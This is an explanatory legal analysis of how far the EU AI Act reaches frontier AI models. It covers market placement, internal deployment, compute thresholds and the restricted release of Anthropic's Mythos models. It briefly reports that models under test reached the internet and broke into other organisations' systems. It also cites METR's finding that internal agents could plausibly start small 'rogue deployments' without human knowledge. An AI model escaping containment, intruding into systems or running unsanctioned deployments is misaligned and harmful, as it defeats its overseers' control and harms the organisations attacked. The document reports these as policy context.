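# Frontier AI activity outside the reach of the EU AI Act

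## What the EU AI Act covers and what it leaves out

The EU AI Act, formally Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. It entered into force on 1 August 2024 and has applied in stages since February 2025. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) amended it in July 2026, postponing many duties for high-risk systems and adding some prohibitions, but left the main paragraphs on scope unchanged.

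"Frontier AI" means the most capable general-purpose models, such as those of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The Act regulates them, mainly from the point at which a company supplies a model to the European market. Much of what makes these models dangerous can happen earlier or elsewhere, whether during training, in the developer's own offices, in military work, or on the computers of strangers who have downloaded the weights (the trained numbers that make up a model). Whether the Act covers any of that depends on a few definitions, several of which legislators took from older law about goods.

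### A product-safety law

Under EU product-safety law, a manufacturer checks a product against the legal requirements, attaches the CE mark to show that it complies, and sells it. National market surveillance authorities then inspect products on sale and can order unsafe ones withdrawn. The manufacturer's duties apply when the product is first supplied, which lawyers call placing on the market, so a prototype that never leaves the workshop needs no CE mark.

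The AI Act follows the same sequence and borrows much of the vocabulary. The European Commission, the EU's executive body, describes the Act's classification of AI systems as in line with existing product-safety legislation. The Act bans a short list of practices, such as social scoring. It sets detailed requirements for high-risk systems, such as software that filters job applications, and requires disclosure for chatbots and deepfakes. It leaves all other AI systems unregulated. The Commission still cites an estimate from the drafting of the proposal that these make up 85% of AI systems.

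That proposal dates from April 2021, according to the entry *EU AI Act* (2024) in AGORA, a database of AI laws, and it had no chapter on general-purpose models. Legislators added one during the negotiations, with its own trigger and enforcer, but kept the timing of product-safety law, which applies when a product is placed on the market. That timing suits lifts and toys, which endanger few people before they are sold, but a frontier model can do harm before anyone buys it. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* that models under test at OpenAI and Anthropic reached the internet in the summer of 2026 and broke into other organisations' systems.

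### Models, systems and who answers for them

A model is the trained component, and a system is the application that someone can use. A language model becomes part of a system once a developer adds other parts, such as a chat window. The Act has no separate category for AI agents, which are programs that take actions through software tools. According to the European Commission, an agent will typically contain a general-purpose model and also count as a system, so the rules for models and the rules for systems can both apply to it.

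The European Commission's text of *Article 3* defines the Act's terms. A provider is anyone who develops an AI system or a general-purpose model, or has one developed, and places it on the market under their own name, whether paid or free. Anyone who puts a system into service under their own name is also its provider. A deployer is anyone who uses an AI system under their own authority, except for personal purposes. A bank that screens job applicants with software it bought is a deployer, and the software company is the provider.

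The Act's rules for general-purpose models impose duties only on the provider. An employer that buys licences for its staff to use a model already on the EU market is not the provider and does not have to check whether the model complies.

The Act defines a general-purpose model as one that displays "significant generality", can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, and can form part of many downstream systems. The definition excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they are placed on the market. Because "significant generality" is hard to measure, the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) suggest, as a rule of thumb, that a model should count as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 floating-point operations (FLOP, single steps of arithmetic) and it can generate text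 or speech, or turn text into images or video. Training a one-billion-parameter model on a large dataset takes roughly that much compute.

What a model can do matters more than whether it meets the compute threshold. A model trained with 10^24 FLOP that can only transcribe speech is not general-purpose, although it exceeds the threshold. A model below the threshold still counts as general-purpose if it can do many different things.

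A company that modifies someone else's model (a "downstream modifier") becomes the provider of the modified model only if the change is significant. The Commission's indicative threshold is a modification that uses more than a third of the compute that went into the original.

### The 10^25 threshold

Stricter duties apply to general-purpose models with systemic risk. *Article 51* puts a model in this class if it has "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The Act presumes that a model has these capabilities once its cumulative training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP, a hundred times the figure for general-purpose models. The European Commission can also designate a model with equivalent capabilities or impact, on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel, and can change the threshold through secondary legislation.

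The compute counted toward the threshold includes pre-training, fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic training data that is not publicly accessible. If a developer generates 100 samples and trains on the best ten, the compute for all 100 counts. Evaluations and red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave) do not count, nor does the compute used to train a larger "parent" model from which the developer distils a smaller one.

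A company could keep a very large model in-house and sell a distilled version whose own training compute stays below 10^25 floating-point operations. Under the rule on distillation, the Commission would not expect the company to follow the stricter rules for the version on sale unless the Commission had designated that version.

According to the European Commission's text of *Article 52*, a provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or learning that it will. In the notification, it may argue that its model is an exception and presents no systemic risk. The Commission has said it will not accept safeguards as a reason, since a model that needs them still presents the risk they are meant to reduce. Making the argument does not suspend the provider's duties.

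### Systems and models under Article 2

Article 2(1) of the EU AI Act defines the law's scope. Its first three points are the most relevant here, and they treat AI systems and AI models differently.

| Activity | AI systems | General-purpose models |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A provider based anywhere places it on the EU market (point a) | Covered | Covered |
| A provider based anywhere puts it into service in the EU (point a) | Covered | No equivalent |
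| A deployer in the EU uses it (point b) | Covered | No equivalent |
| A provider or deployer is outside the EU, but someone uses the output in the EU (point c) | Covered | No equivalent |

Putting into service means supplying a system for first use in the EU, either to a deployer or for the provider's own use. The Act defines the phrase only for systems. Article 1 likewise lists rules for placing systems on the market, putting them into service and using them, but for models it lists only rules on placing them on the market.

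If a company in Paris builds a tool for screening CVs and uses it only on its own applicants, it has put a system into service and will have to meet the high-risk requirements when they start to apply. If the same company trains a frontier model and lets only its own researchers use it, it has not clearly done anything with the model that point (a) covers.

The Act may apply to internal use for two reasons. The Commission treats some internal use as placing a model on the market. The researchers also presumably reach the model through a chat window or a coding tool, which is a system, so the rules for systems may apply even where the rules for models do not. The rules for systems are light, however, unless the system is high-risk or falls under a prohibition or a disclosure duty.

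### The exclusions

An activity that falls within paragraph 1 may still escape through the rest of Article 2:

- The Act does not apply outside the scope of EU law, and it does not affect the member states' powers over national security (Article 2(3)).
- It does not apply to AI systems that anyone markets or uses exclusively for military, defence or national-security purposes, nor to systems kept off the EU market whose output serves only those purposes in the EU (also Article 2(3)).
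- Foreign public authorities and international organisations are exempt when they use AI systems under agreements on police or judicial cooperation, provided they offer adequate safeguards for fundamental rights (Article 2(4)).
- Systems and models are exempt if their sole purpose, in development and in use, is scientific research and development (Article 2(6)).
- Research, testing and development are exempt before a system or model reaches the market or goes into service, except for testing in real-world conditions (Article 2(8)).
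- People who use AI systems for purely personal purposes have none of a deployer's duties (Article 2(10)).
- Free and open-source AI systems are exempt unless they are high-risk or fall under the prohibitions or the disclosure rules (Article 2(12)).
- For high-risk AI in certain products with their own safety regimes, such as aircraft and motor vehicles, only a few articles of the Act apply (Article 2(2)).

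The Act's two research exclusions mention models, but its military and open-source exclusions mention only systems. Publishing a general-purpose model under an open licence therefore does not take it outside the Act. An open licence does exempt the provider from preparing technical documentation, giving information to companies that build on the model, and appointing an EU representative, unless the model has systemic risk.

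### Duties, dates and fines

Every provider of a general-purpose model must have a policy for complying with EU copyright law and publish a summary of the training content. Unless the open-source relief applies, it must also document the model for the authorities and for downstream companies, and appoint a representative if it is based outside the EU. A provider of a model with systemic risk must also evaluate the model, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model and its physical infrastructure against intrusion and theft.

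These duties have applied since 2 August 2025. The European Commission's web page *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models* gives 2 August 2026 as the date the Commission's enforcement powers begin. Providers of models on the market before August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply.

This grace period is longer in practice than it sounds, because the European Commission regards all versions that a provider derives from one large pre-training run as a single model. The Commission acknowledges that a release with a new name may therefore still fall under the transitional rule. The main duties for high-risk systems start even later, in 2027 and 2028, after the delay described in Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026).

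National authorities supervise most AI systems, but the Commission alone enforces the rules for models, through its AI Office. It can request information, evaluate a model, require measures up to recall, and impose fines. Article 101 caps fines at 3% of the provider's worldwide turnover in the previous financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher, so the 3% cap applies to any company with turnover above €500 million. To impose a fine, the Commission must find that the provider acted intentionally or negligently. It can also fine a provider for withholding information or refusing access to a model.

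Enforcement is at an early stage. Stanciuc reported that in early December 2026 the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic but had sent them only requests for information.

### Whose interpretation counts

The Commission's non-binding guidelines of July 2025 set out how it understands the rules for AI models and how it intends to enforce them, subject to the facts of each case. Some of the hardest questions about scope depend heavily on a few words in the guidelines. For instance, the Commission's position on internal use appears as one item in a list of examples.

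The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is voluntary. Independent experts chaired the drafting, and nearly 1,000 stakeholders took part. Its chapters on transparency and copyright are for all providers of general-purpose models, and its Safety and Security Chapter is for providers of models with systemic risk. The Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, have confirmed that the Code is an adequate way to demonstrate compliance.

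A company that signs the Code can expect the Commission to concentrate on whether it keeps to it, and the Commission may count doing so in the company's favour when setting a fine. A company that does not sign must show by other means that it complies, and should expect more requests for information. Signing does not create a legal presumption of conformity, which will come only from harmonised standards, the technical norms that European standards bodies write.

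Only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively. The guidelines are therefore a good basis for predicting what the Commission will do, but a weaker one for predicting how the Court would rule if a provider challenged the Commission.

### Questions to put to any activity

The order matters, because an early answer can make the later questions unnecessary.

1. Is it a general-purpose model? Start with the 10^23 FLOP test and then look at what the model can do. If it is narrower than that, only the rules for systems can apply.
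2. Has anyone placed it on the EU market? This means a first supply for distribution or use in the EU in the course of a commercial activity, paid or free.
3. Is it in internal use, and for what? Some internal uses count as market placement in the Commission's view, and the tool through which employees reach the model may be a system in service in the EU.
4. Does an exclusion apply? Check whether it covers models or only systems, and whether the activity still meets its conditions.
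5. Which duties follow? The answer depends on whether the model has systemic risk, when it first reached the market, and whether its provider released it under an open licence.
6. Can the Commission enforce them? It needs a provider it can identify and a measure that would still have an effect, which is doubtful once copies of the weights are in many hands.

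## Deciding whether a model has been placed on the EU market

The Act's duties for a general-purpose model fall on a developer that places it on the EU market, although a few apply before then, such as the duty to notify the Commission of a model that will cross the systemic-risk threshold. In the European Commission's text of Article 3, placing on the market means "the first making available" of a system or model on the Union market (point 9). Making available means supplying it for distribution or use on that market "in the course of a commercial activity", whether paid or free (point 10). Neither point requires a public launch or a copy of the weights in Europe.

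### The parts of the definition

The European Commission's 2025 guidelines refer readers to its handbook on product law, *The ‘Blue Guide’ on the implementation of EU product rules 2022* (2022), for the meaning of these terms. Some of the handbook needs adapting to apply to AI models.

A model is placed on the market when it is first made available in the EU, but "first" applies differently to models than to physical products. Each individual product is placed on the market once, as the European Commission (2024) explained in slides on the Blue Guide, so a factory that sells ten thousand kettles makes ten thousand placements. A model has no separate units, and the Commission treats all of a provider's versions from one large pre-training run as a single model, so they all count as placed on the date the first EU customer gets any of them. Anyone assessing a new, tightly restricted version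 should therefore check whether the developer already sells an earlier version from the same run in the EU.

Supply can begin before delivery. Under the Blue Guide's wording, which the nonwovens trade association EDANA reproduces in an annex on product safety, an advertisement or invitation to purchase can count as supply if the product already exists. By analogy, a sign-up page aimed at European companies may count once the model is finished, but an announcement of a model still in training does not.

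Whether a model is placed on the EU market depends on where the customers are, regardless of where the servers are. For online sales of goods, the Commission asks whether the offer targets end users in the Union. Supply for export does not count, so a Dublin subsidiary that supplies a model only to customers in Brazil has not placed it on the EU market.

### The Commission's examples

The European Commission's (2025) guidelines give eight examples of supply to other people and one about internal use.

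| How the model first reaches the EU | What the example shows |
| --- | --- |
| An API, through which customers' software sends requests to the model | The weights can stay on the developer's servers. |
| A public repository | The upload counts, so nobody has to prove that a European downloaded the file. The uploader is the provider, and the host is not. |
| A cloud computing service | Renting out access is supply. |
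| A copy on a customer's own infrastructure | One private customer is enough. |
| A chatbot on a website, or a mobile app in an app store | A company that releases the product also places the model inside it on the market. |
| A software library or a physical copy | The format makes no difference. |

Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025) compares the draft and final guidelines and reports that every example of supply in the final version mentions the Union market, which the draft did not do consistently. An API offered worldwide except to European customers therefore does not match the final version's API example.

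The Commission says each case needs its own assessment. Still, these eight examples closely follow Article 3(10) and recital 97 of the Act, which mentions libraries, APIs, downloads and physical copies, so a provider would be unlikely to persuade the Court of Justice that the examples are wrong.

### Restricted release: Anthropic's Mythos models

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. It gave the model only to selected partners, through Project Glasswing, so they could repair their software before such models became common. According to The Decoder's *Claude Mythos is a wake-up call for Europe's AI safety apparatus*, the partners were 12 US technology companies (including Apple, Microsoft and Amazon) and another 40 organisations that Anthropic did not name. Of the eight European national cybersecurity agencies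 whose officials spoke to POLITICO, only Germany's confirmed that it was in talks with Anthropic about Mythos, and it had not been able to test the model.

The Commission said on 17 April that Anthropic's cybersecurity models were not yet available in the EU, according to Reuters' *Anthropic talks to EU, including on its cyber security models, Commission says* (2026). Laura Caroli, a researcher who helped draft the Act, told POLITICO that the EU was on the sidelines because Anthropic had not released the model on the market. A release would have brought binding duties.

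Caroli's conclusion fits the facts of April, provided no partner was using the model in the EU. But a restricted release can still be a market release, because Article 3(10) sets no minimum number of customers and vetting customers does not make the supply less commercial.

By June, Anthropic had announced in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) that it was extending the programme to about 150 more organisations in more than 15 countries, without naming the countries. Holland's *Anthropic expands 'Project Glasswing' AI vulnerability scanning to Europe and Asia* listed Germany among them. If that is right, and a German company began using Mythos Preview on its own code, then Anthropic had placed the model on the EU market.

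The AI Act's exclusion for research and testing stops applying once a model is on the market. Anthropic might argue that Glasswing was a test before release, and the law firm CMS's *Mythos, Project Glasswing and regulating catastrophic risk caused by AI models* suggested in the spring that the company could probably rely on the exclusion. But Glasswing's partners were doing real work with the model, and by June they had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws.

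Meanwhile, the Commission had been trying for weeks to get access, without success, and had held four or five meetings with the company, Schaefer (2026) reported in May in *Anthropic shuts the EU out of its most advanced cyber AI model*. Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said the Commission would make sure it received access "if needed" once its enforcement powers began in August, according to LaCasse in *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model*.

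Anthropic then offered ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, access. In mid-June, before ENISA could use it, the US government ordered the company to suspend foreign nationals' access to its most advanced models, and Anthropic disabled them for everyone, Euronext reported. On 1 July the Commission said the offer had not yet led to "effective access", according to MLex's *EU to 'intensify' Anthropic discussions over Claude Mythos access* (2026). The US restrictions had ended by mid-July. On 10 September Regnier confirmed that ENISA was testing a later model, Mythos 5, according to AFP's *EU's cybersecurity agency tests Mythos AI model after Anthropic grants access* (2026). Version 5.1 remained closed for the time being, Nieuws.nl's *EU-cyberwaakhond test Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI* (2026) reported.

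ENISA received the access after the Commission's powers had begun, but ENISA does not enforce the Act's rules for models, and Regnier credited "constructive engagement" with Anthropic. The access is therefore poor evidence of whether the Commission thinks Mythos is on the EU market. The Commission also had an argument based on the Code of Practice, which Anthropic has signed. Regnier said in April that signatories must assess and reduce risks from a service that "may or may not be offered" in Europe.

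### Releasing a model everywhere except the EU

A developer that never supplies a model in the EU has not placed it on the market there. Technical blocks, such as refusing European billing addresses, prevent most supply and are good evidence that the offer does not target Europeans. Terms that ban EU use are weaker evidence. Slaughter and May's *The EU AI Act* (2026) notes that the Commission's draft guidelines on high-risk systems cast doubt on relying on such terms alone. The Commission's transparency guidelines are more favourable to providers, stating that incidental, unforeseeable or unauthorised downstream use should not by itself trigger duties. But a developer that bans EU use in its terms while invoicing an EU customer every month will struggle to call that use unauthorised. Both sets of guidelines concern AI systems, so they apply to models only by analogy.

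CMS also raised the possibility that someone might use a model blocked in the EU to attack computers there. The rule on output used in the EU covers only AI systems, so such an attack would not place the model on the market.

Under the guidelines, a model can also reach the EU market as part of another company's product. Suppose a developer in Seoul licenses a model to a software company in Toronto, which builds it into a legal assistant and sells the assistant in France. The model reaches the EU market when the assistant does, and the Seoul developer is the model's provider, even if it has no European customers of its own.

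The developer can avoid this by excluding distribution and use in the EU "in a clear and unequivocal way". The exclusion must also cover building the model into systems meant for the EU, so a licence that only forbids direct sales to Europeans would probably not be enough. If the exclusion is valid, the Toronto company becomes the provider of the model as well as the assistant.

The Toronto company would then have to publish a summary of training data that it never saw. If the model had systemic risk, the company would also have to evaluate it and secure it against theft. It could hardly do this without help from the developer in Seoul. In practice, a clear exclusion should therefore deter careful companies from selling such products in the EU.

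The Commission's rule is also open to challenge. Under Article 3(3), a provider must have developed the model or had it developed, and the Toronto company has done neither. The Commission says it wants every general-purpose model used in the Union to comply with the Act. That aim is sensible, but the Court may find the definition too narrow to achieve it.

### Universities and non-profits

Whether the Act applies to a university that gives a model away depends on whether the university supplied the model in the course of a commercial activity. Free supply can be commercial, so giving the model away does not by itself exempt the university. Being a public body does not exempt it either, because public authorities can be providers.

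The Blue Guide, as EDANA reproduces it, defines commercial activity as providing goods in a business-related context, which a non-profit organisation can also do. The factors for judging this include how regularly the supplier provides the product, the product's characteristics and the supplier's intentions. The Commission's guidelines give no example of a non-commercial model release, so deciding whether a release is commercial depends mostly on these factors.

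If a laboratory uploads a model once, alongside a paper, so that other researchers can check the results, it has a good case that the release is non-commercial. The case weakens if the laboratory issues regular versions, runs an API for companies or builds the model for an industrial sponsor. When several institutions develop a model together, the Commission usually regards the coordinator as the provider.

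The guidelines' tests for monetisation, which cover advertising and some collection of personal data, determine whether an open-source model qualifies for lighter duties. They do not define commercial activity. The exclusion for scientific research is also separate from the test for commercial activity, and a model can fail to meet its conditions even if the release was non-commercial.

### A procedure, applied to three releases

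1. Check whether the developer already supplies another version from the same pre-training run in the EU. If it does, the model is already on the market.
2. List everyone outside the company who has received the model or an offer of it, including through resellers and cloud services.
3. Find out whether any of them use it or pass it on in the EU. A customer's head office may be in New York and its users in Frankfurt.
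4. Ask whether the supply took place in a business context. Ignore the price.
5. If there is no direct supply to the EU, look for products there that contain the model. If there are any, check whether the developer clearly excluded the EU.

Claude Mythos Preview, as Anthropic released it in April 2026, was probably not on the EU market. Anthropic had supplied it to about 50 organisations in a business context, but the Commission said it was not available in the EU. That last point is the least certain, because the partners included Amazon and JPMorganChase, which both have staff in Europe. If Anthropic let those staff use the model, the conclusion could change.

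By contrast, OpenAI did place ChatGPT 5.5-Cyber, from May 2026, on the EU market, although it also restricted access to the model. Schaefer reported that OpenAI was sharing it with the Commission's AI Office, governments and businesses under an EU Cyber Action Plan. Giving a model to European businesses to defend their networks is a market supply, whether or not they pay, although showing it to a regulator is not obviously one. The placement therefore occurred when the first of those businesses gained access.

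Mythos 5 is harder to classify. Anthropic released it to approved partners in June 2026, and by September ENISA was testing it. ENISA is based in Greece, so the model is being used in the EU, and supply to a public agency can still be commercial. Anthropic could argue that an agency examining a model's dangers is more like an inspector than a customer. But Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* (2026) described the planned access as membership of Project Glasswing, which companies had also joined. Mythos 5 is probably on the EU market, but ENISA's access is weak support for that conclusion. The case would be much stronger if even one partner were a European company, or if there were evidence that Mythos 5 came from the same pre-training run as a model already on sale in the EU.

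### How a wrong answer comes to light

A developer may mistakenly believe that it has no European customers. Suppose it sells API access to a reseller in Texas, and a bank in Amsterdam has been using the model through the reseller for five months. The developer may learn this only when the bank asks for the technical documentation that the Act entitles companies building on a model to receive.

According to Cooley's *The new blue EU updates key Blue Guide to products laws* (2022), the Commission regards physical delivery of an online order to an end user in the EU as "irrefutable confirmation" that the product is on the market. The bank receives nothing physical, but account records and invoices would be comparable evidence.

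The developer should then read its contract with the reseller. If the contract allowed worldwide resale, the developer supplied the model for distribution in the EU and placed it on the market there no later than the bank's first access. If the contract clearly excluded the EU, the developer has a good defence for the five months, but not for continuing to serve the bank after the letter arrives.

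It is less clear who would be responsible for the model in that case. The law has a category of importer for physical goods and for AI systems, but the Act's definitions of importer and distributor mention only AI systems, so a reseller that provides only access to a model fits neither. The guidelines' rule for excluded markets does not clearly apply to the reseller either, because the reseller has not built the model into a system.

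If the developer did place the model on the market, it has already missed a deadline. A provider outside the EU must appoint its representative before placement, and a signatory of the Code must also finish assessing systemic risks by then. Cutting off the bank ends the supply but does not undo the placement. The Commission can fine a provider for negligence, so the developer will want to show how it tried to prevent EU access, using records of its blocking rules, its resellers' contracts and the countries customers connected from.

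## Deciding whether the Act covers models used only inside a company

Eight of the Commission's nine examples of market placement involve someone outside the company. In the ninth, a developer uses a model for its own internal processes. Researchers call this internal deployment, and it may last for a few weeks before a public release or for the model's whole life. The Commission regards a model used this way as placed on the market if the processes are essential for providing a product or service to third parties, or if they affect the rights of people in the Union.

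The Act never mentions internal deployment by name, and lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers it. In September, Andrš (2026) argued in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* that the Act may cover models a company never releases. A month later, Constantin (2026) reported in *AI must remain under human direction* that lawyers were contesting the Act's reach while the AI Office looked into OpenAI and Anthropic.

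The question of whether the Act covers an internal model arises mainly when the model comes from a new pre-training run. The Commission treats all versions from one run as a single model, so an internal version of a model already on sale in Europe is also on the market.

### How far internal use has gone

Much of the outside evidence comes from METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, had access to the most capable internal models of Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and to non-public information about how the companies used and monitored them. The internal models were on average about two months ahead of public ones, according to METR's full report, as quoted in *Internal deployment in the AI Act* (Pistillo, 2026). The lead can be longer; OpenAI's staff had GPT-4 six months before the public did.

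METR also examined whether AI agents inside these companies could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. It concluded that the agents plausibly could start small rogue deployments but could not make them highly robust against security measures. It expected such deployments to become substantially more robust within months.

By the autumn, agents were doing a good deal of OpenAI's research. OpenAI published measurements in November in *Research acceleration* (2026). Udinmwen (2026) reported in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks on their own. They succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed 75% of complex tasks in inference coding (work on the software that runs a finished model). In a September post, also titled *Research acceleration* (2026), OpenAI had announced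 an "automated research intern" that can carry out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still chose the research priorities and decided whether to scale, pause or deploy systems.

Internal models also tend to have fewer safeguards and more access. Kwon and Casper (2026) point out in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* that companies use in-house "helpful-only" versions that comply with any request, and that an internal system may be able to change experimental code or launch training runs.

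### The arguments that cover internal systems

Pistillo's commentary of May 2026 begins with AI systems, where the Act's wording most clearly supports coverage. For example, a developer might give its engineers a coding agent built on an unreleased model. Article 2(1)(a) covers providers that put a system into service in the Union, which under Article 3(11) includes supplying it "for own use in the Union". The Act does not define "supply", which Pistillo takes to mean making available. The definition of an AI system does not distinguish between tools for staff and tools for customers. A system must also be put into service for its intended purpose, but the provider sets that purpose under Article 3(12), and it can be in-house coding.

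The commentary's most secure step is reading "own use" to include use by the developer's staff, since it is hard to see what else the words would be for. It is less clear what counts as use "in the Union", because an engineer in Dublin may be using a program that runs on a server in Iowa. The engineer's location is a more sensible test than the server's. The Commission takes a similar view of online sales, where it looks at the customers an offer targets.

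Article 2(1)(b) covers deployers in the Union. Pistillo finds nothing in the definition of a deployer that limits the kind of use, and suggests that a foreign developer's technical staff in the EU could qualify. Their employer fits the definition more naturally, since the staff use the agent under the company's authority.

Under Article 2(1)(c), the Act also covers providers and deployers outside the EU if someone uses the system's output in the EU. Pistillo's example is a company that runs an AI research system abroad and shares the results with its European staff, who use them. Output includes content, predictions, recommendations and decisions, so a research memo or a block of code would count.

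Even if all three arguments succeed, they would change little for a frontier model, because they apply only to AI systems and a coding agent is not normally high-risk. The developer would not have to evaluate the model, reduce its systemic risks or protect its weights from theft unless the model itself counts as placed on the market.

### Two ways to reach the model

In one argument, Pistillo reads "placing on the market" very widely. Article 3(10) requires commercial supply on the Union market. The Blue Guide ties commercial activity to a business context, and the EU's 2023 deforestation regulation defines commercial activity to include use in a trader's own business. On this reading, a company that gives its staff a model to use in its own business could be placing it on the market. Pistillo says the Commission's ninth example appears to confirm this, but quotes only the words "internal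 processes" and omits the two conditions attached to them.

Pistillo admits that this reading strains the natural meaning of the phrase and leaves little difference between placing on the market and putting into service. The Blue Guide also weighs against it, describing making available as an offer or agreement between at least two persons. Under the Guide, products made for one's own use are not placed on the market unless the law in question covers own use, and the AI Act covers own use only for systems. The deforestation regulation gives the reading little support, because its definition includes business use and the AI Act's does not.

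Pistillo finds the other argument more persuasive. It relies on the EU AI Act's *Recital 97*, one of the numbered paragraphs at the start of the law that explain its provisions. It has three steps:

1. To do useful work inside a company, a model needs other components, such as an interface and access to code and computing power. With those it is part of an AI system. Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, for example, is a coding agent that contains Gemini models, and Google used it to improve its data centres, its chip design and the training of the models underlying AlphaEvolve itself.
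2. When the company makes that system available to staff in the Union, it puts the system into service for its own use.
3. Under recital 97, once a provider has built its own model into its own system and put the system into service, the model "should be considered to be placed on the market". The duties for models then apply alongside those for systems.

The European Commission repeats the third step in its guidelines, separately from the nine examples, so it has two possible grounds for saying that an internal model is on the market.

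Pistillo also argues from consistency that if the Act excluded both internal general-purpose models and the systems built on them, it would cover in-house tools built on weak, narrow models but not those built on the most capable ones. That would be odd, but it follows only if the Act excludes the systems too, and nothing in Article 2(1)(a) does so. A company can accept that its coding agent is a regulated system and still deny that the Act's duties for models apply to the model inside it.

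### What the Act's wording leaves out

The main argument against coverage is that Article 2(1)(a) uses "putting into service" only for systems, not models. Article 3(11) and the definition of a provider in Article 3(3) limit the phrase in the same way, and the repetition makes a drafting mistake unlikely. Pistillo speculates that legislators may have seen no need to mention models because people use models through systems.

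A company can also cite the exception for research and prototyping in the Act's definition of a general-purpose model. This exception is less helpful than it looks because it ends once the model is placed on the market. A company relying on it must therefore first show that building the model into an internal tool did not count as placing it on the market. The Act's two general research exclusions raise separate questions.

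The more serious difficulty for Pistillo is in recital 97 itself. Immediately after the sentence on integration, the recital says that the duties for models should "in any case not apply" when a company uses its own model for purely internal processes that are not essential for providing a product or service to third parties and do not affect people's rights. Pistillo quotes this sentence in a footnote but does not examine it. Kwon and Casper, who follow an earlier version of Pistillo's analysis, conclude that most internal general-purpose models in operational use would be covered, and do not discuss the sentence. Both analyses therefore overstate the case for coverage, because the exclusion still applies to a model built into an in-house tool if the tool is used only for such processes.

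Recital 97 describes when the duties do not apply, but the ninth example in the Commission's guidelines uses it to describe when a model is on the market. The second does not follow from the first, just as a rule exempting unpaid employees under 18 from a tax does not by itself tax everyone else. The Commission needs the sentence on integration for a general rule, and that sentence requires a system that is on the market or in service. Both the ninth example and the European Commission's *General FAQ* omit this requirement.

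### Is building the next model a purely internal process?

A company avoids the duties only if it meets both conditions in recital 97. The conditions are hardest to apply when a company uses its best model to help build a better one, which is the use that worries researchers most.

In the recital and the guidelines, "essential" describes the processes, not the model. A company cannot sell its next model without training it, so on this reading training is essential whether AI does 5% or 95% of the research. A company might prefer to ask whether the model is essential, because it could then argue that its agents finish fewer than half of the two-to-four-hour tasks, that people do the rest, and that the next model would still arrive without the agents, only later.

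The company has a better argument about timing. "Providing" a product suggests that the product exists, and the successor may turn out badly and never go on sale. The argument is persuasive for early experiments with a new architecture, but much less so for the final training of a model with a launch date. It does not apply to work on a current service. If agents write the inference code that handles customers' requests, they are taking part in a process essential to something the company already sells.

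Whether the work affects people's rights depends largely on the data it uses. An agent that speeds up chip code probably affects no one's rights, but one that sorts European users' conversations into training data for the next model handles personal data, whose protection is a fundamental right in the EU. The Court of Justice would probably require a more direct effect than the risk that the work leads to a dangerous successor model. One could argue that such a model would threaten everyone's rights, but accepting that argument would leave almost no internal use of a frontier model exempt.

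| Internal use | Essential to a product or service for third parties? | Affects people's rights? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Summarising the company's own meetings | No | Probably not, unless managers use it to monitor staff |
| Writing code for a service already on sale | Yes | Not by itself |
| Building a successor for sale | Probably, and more clearly as launch approaches | Depends on the training data |
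| Screening job applicants in Paris | Probably not | Yes |
| Deciding which European users' accounts to close | Probably | Yes |

A developer that builds a successor model to sell will therefore usually not qualify for the exemption. A laboratory that sells nothing, and plans to sell nothing until its research is finished, has a much better claim to it, even though its internal models could be as dangerous as any other developer's.

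The exemption may not apply to frontier models. The next sentence of recital 97 provides that models with systemic risk "should always be subject to the relevant obligations". Because this sentence directly follows the exemption and uses the word "always", it reads naturally as an exception to it. If that reading is right, the developer of a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP would normally have to meet those obligations once it had put the model into service in the Union as part of a system, even if the model were used only to summarise meetings.

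A company would argue that "relevant" obligations are only those that already apply, so the sentence adds nothing for a model that is not on the market. The Commission's guidelines somewhat support this reading because their ninth example sets the same two conditions for every general-purpose model, with no exception for models with systemic risk. The sentence is too ambiguous to decide a case on its own, but it would help a court already inclined to find that the Act covers the model.

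### How much weight a recital can carry

Recitals are not binding. In *Casa Fleischhandels* (1989), the Court of Justice held that a recital may help interpret a legal rule but cannot itself be one. In *Nilsson* (1998), the Court held that a preamble cannot justify departing from a law's provisions. In *Deutsches Milch-Kontor* (2005), it added that a preamble cannot justify interpreting those provisions in a way clearly contrary to their wording.

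Pistillo cites *Nilsson* and similar cases against recital 109, which appears to exempt more scientific use than Article 2(6) does. A company could use the same cases against recital 97, arguing that Article 3(10) requires "supply" and that a company does not supply anything to itself.

This objection is weaker when the staff work for a separate company. Many US developers employ Europeans through a local subsidiary, which is a different legal person from the parent. Giving that subsidiary access to a model for business purposes looks fairly close to supply on the Union market in the ordinary sense, and recital 97 only confirms it. When the developer and user are the same legal person, the argument that the Act applies depends much more on the recital.

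The exemption for internal processes also has a weak basis, because it appears only in recital 97, not in any article. Articles 53 and 55 impose their duties on models that are on the market without mentioning internal processes. A company that persuaded the Court to disregard recital 97 would therefore lose the exemption along with the sentence on integration. That might still help the company, because the Commission would have to rely on the articles alone to prove that the model had been supplied.

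The Court will more likely read the recital as a whole and treat it as explaining what "placing on the market" means for a model inside a system. Because the Act does not define "supply", this reading does not plainly contradict the articles. It also serves the Act's aim of protecting health, safety and fundamental rights. On this reading, an internal model in service in the Union is on the market unless it qualifies for the exemption.

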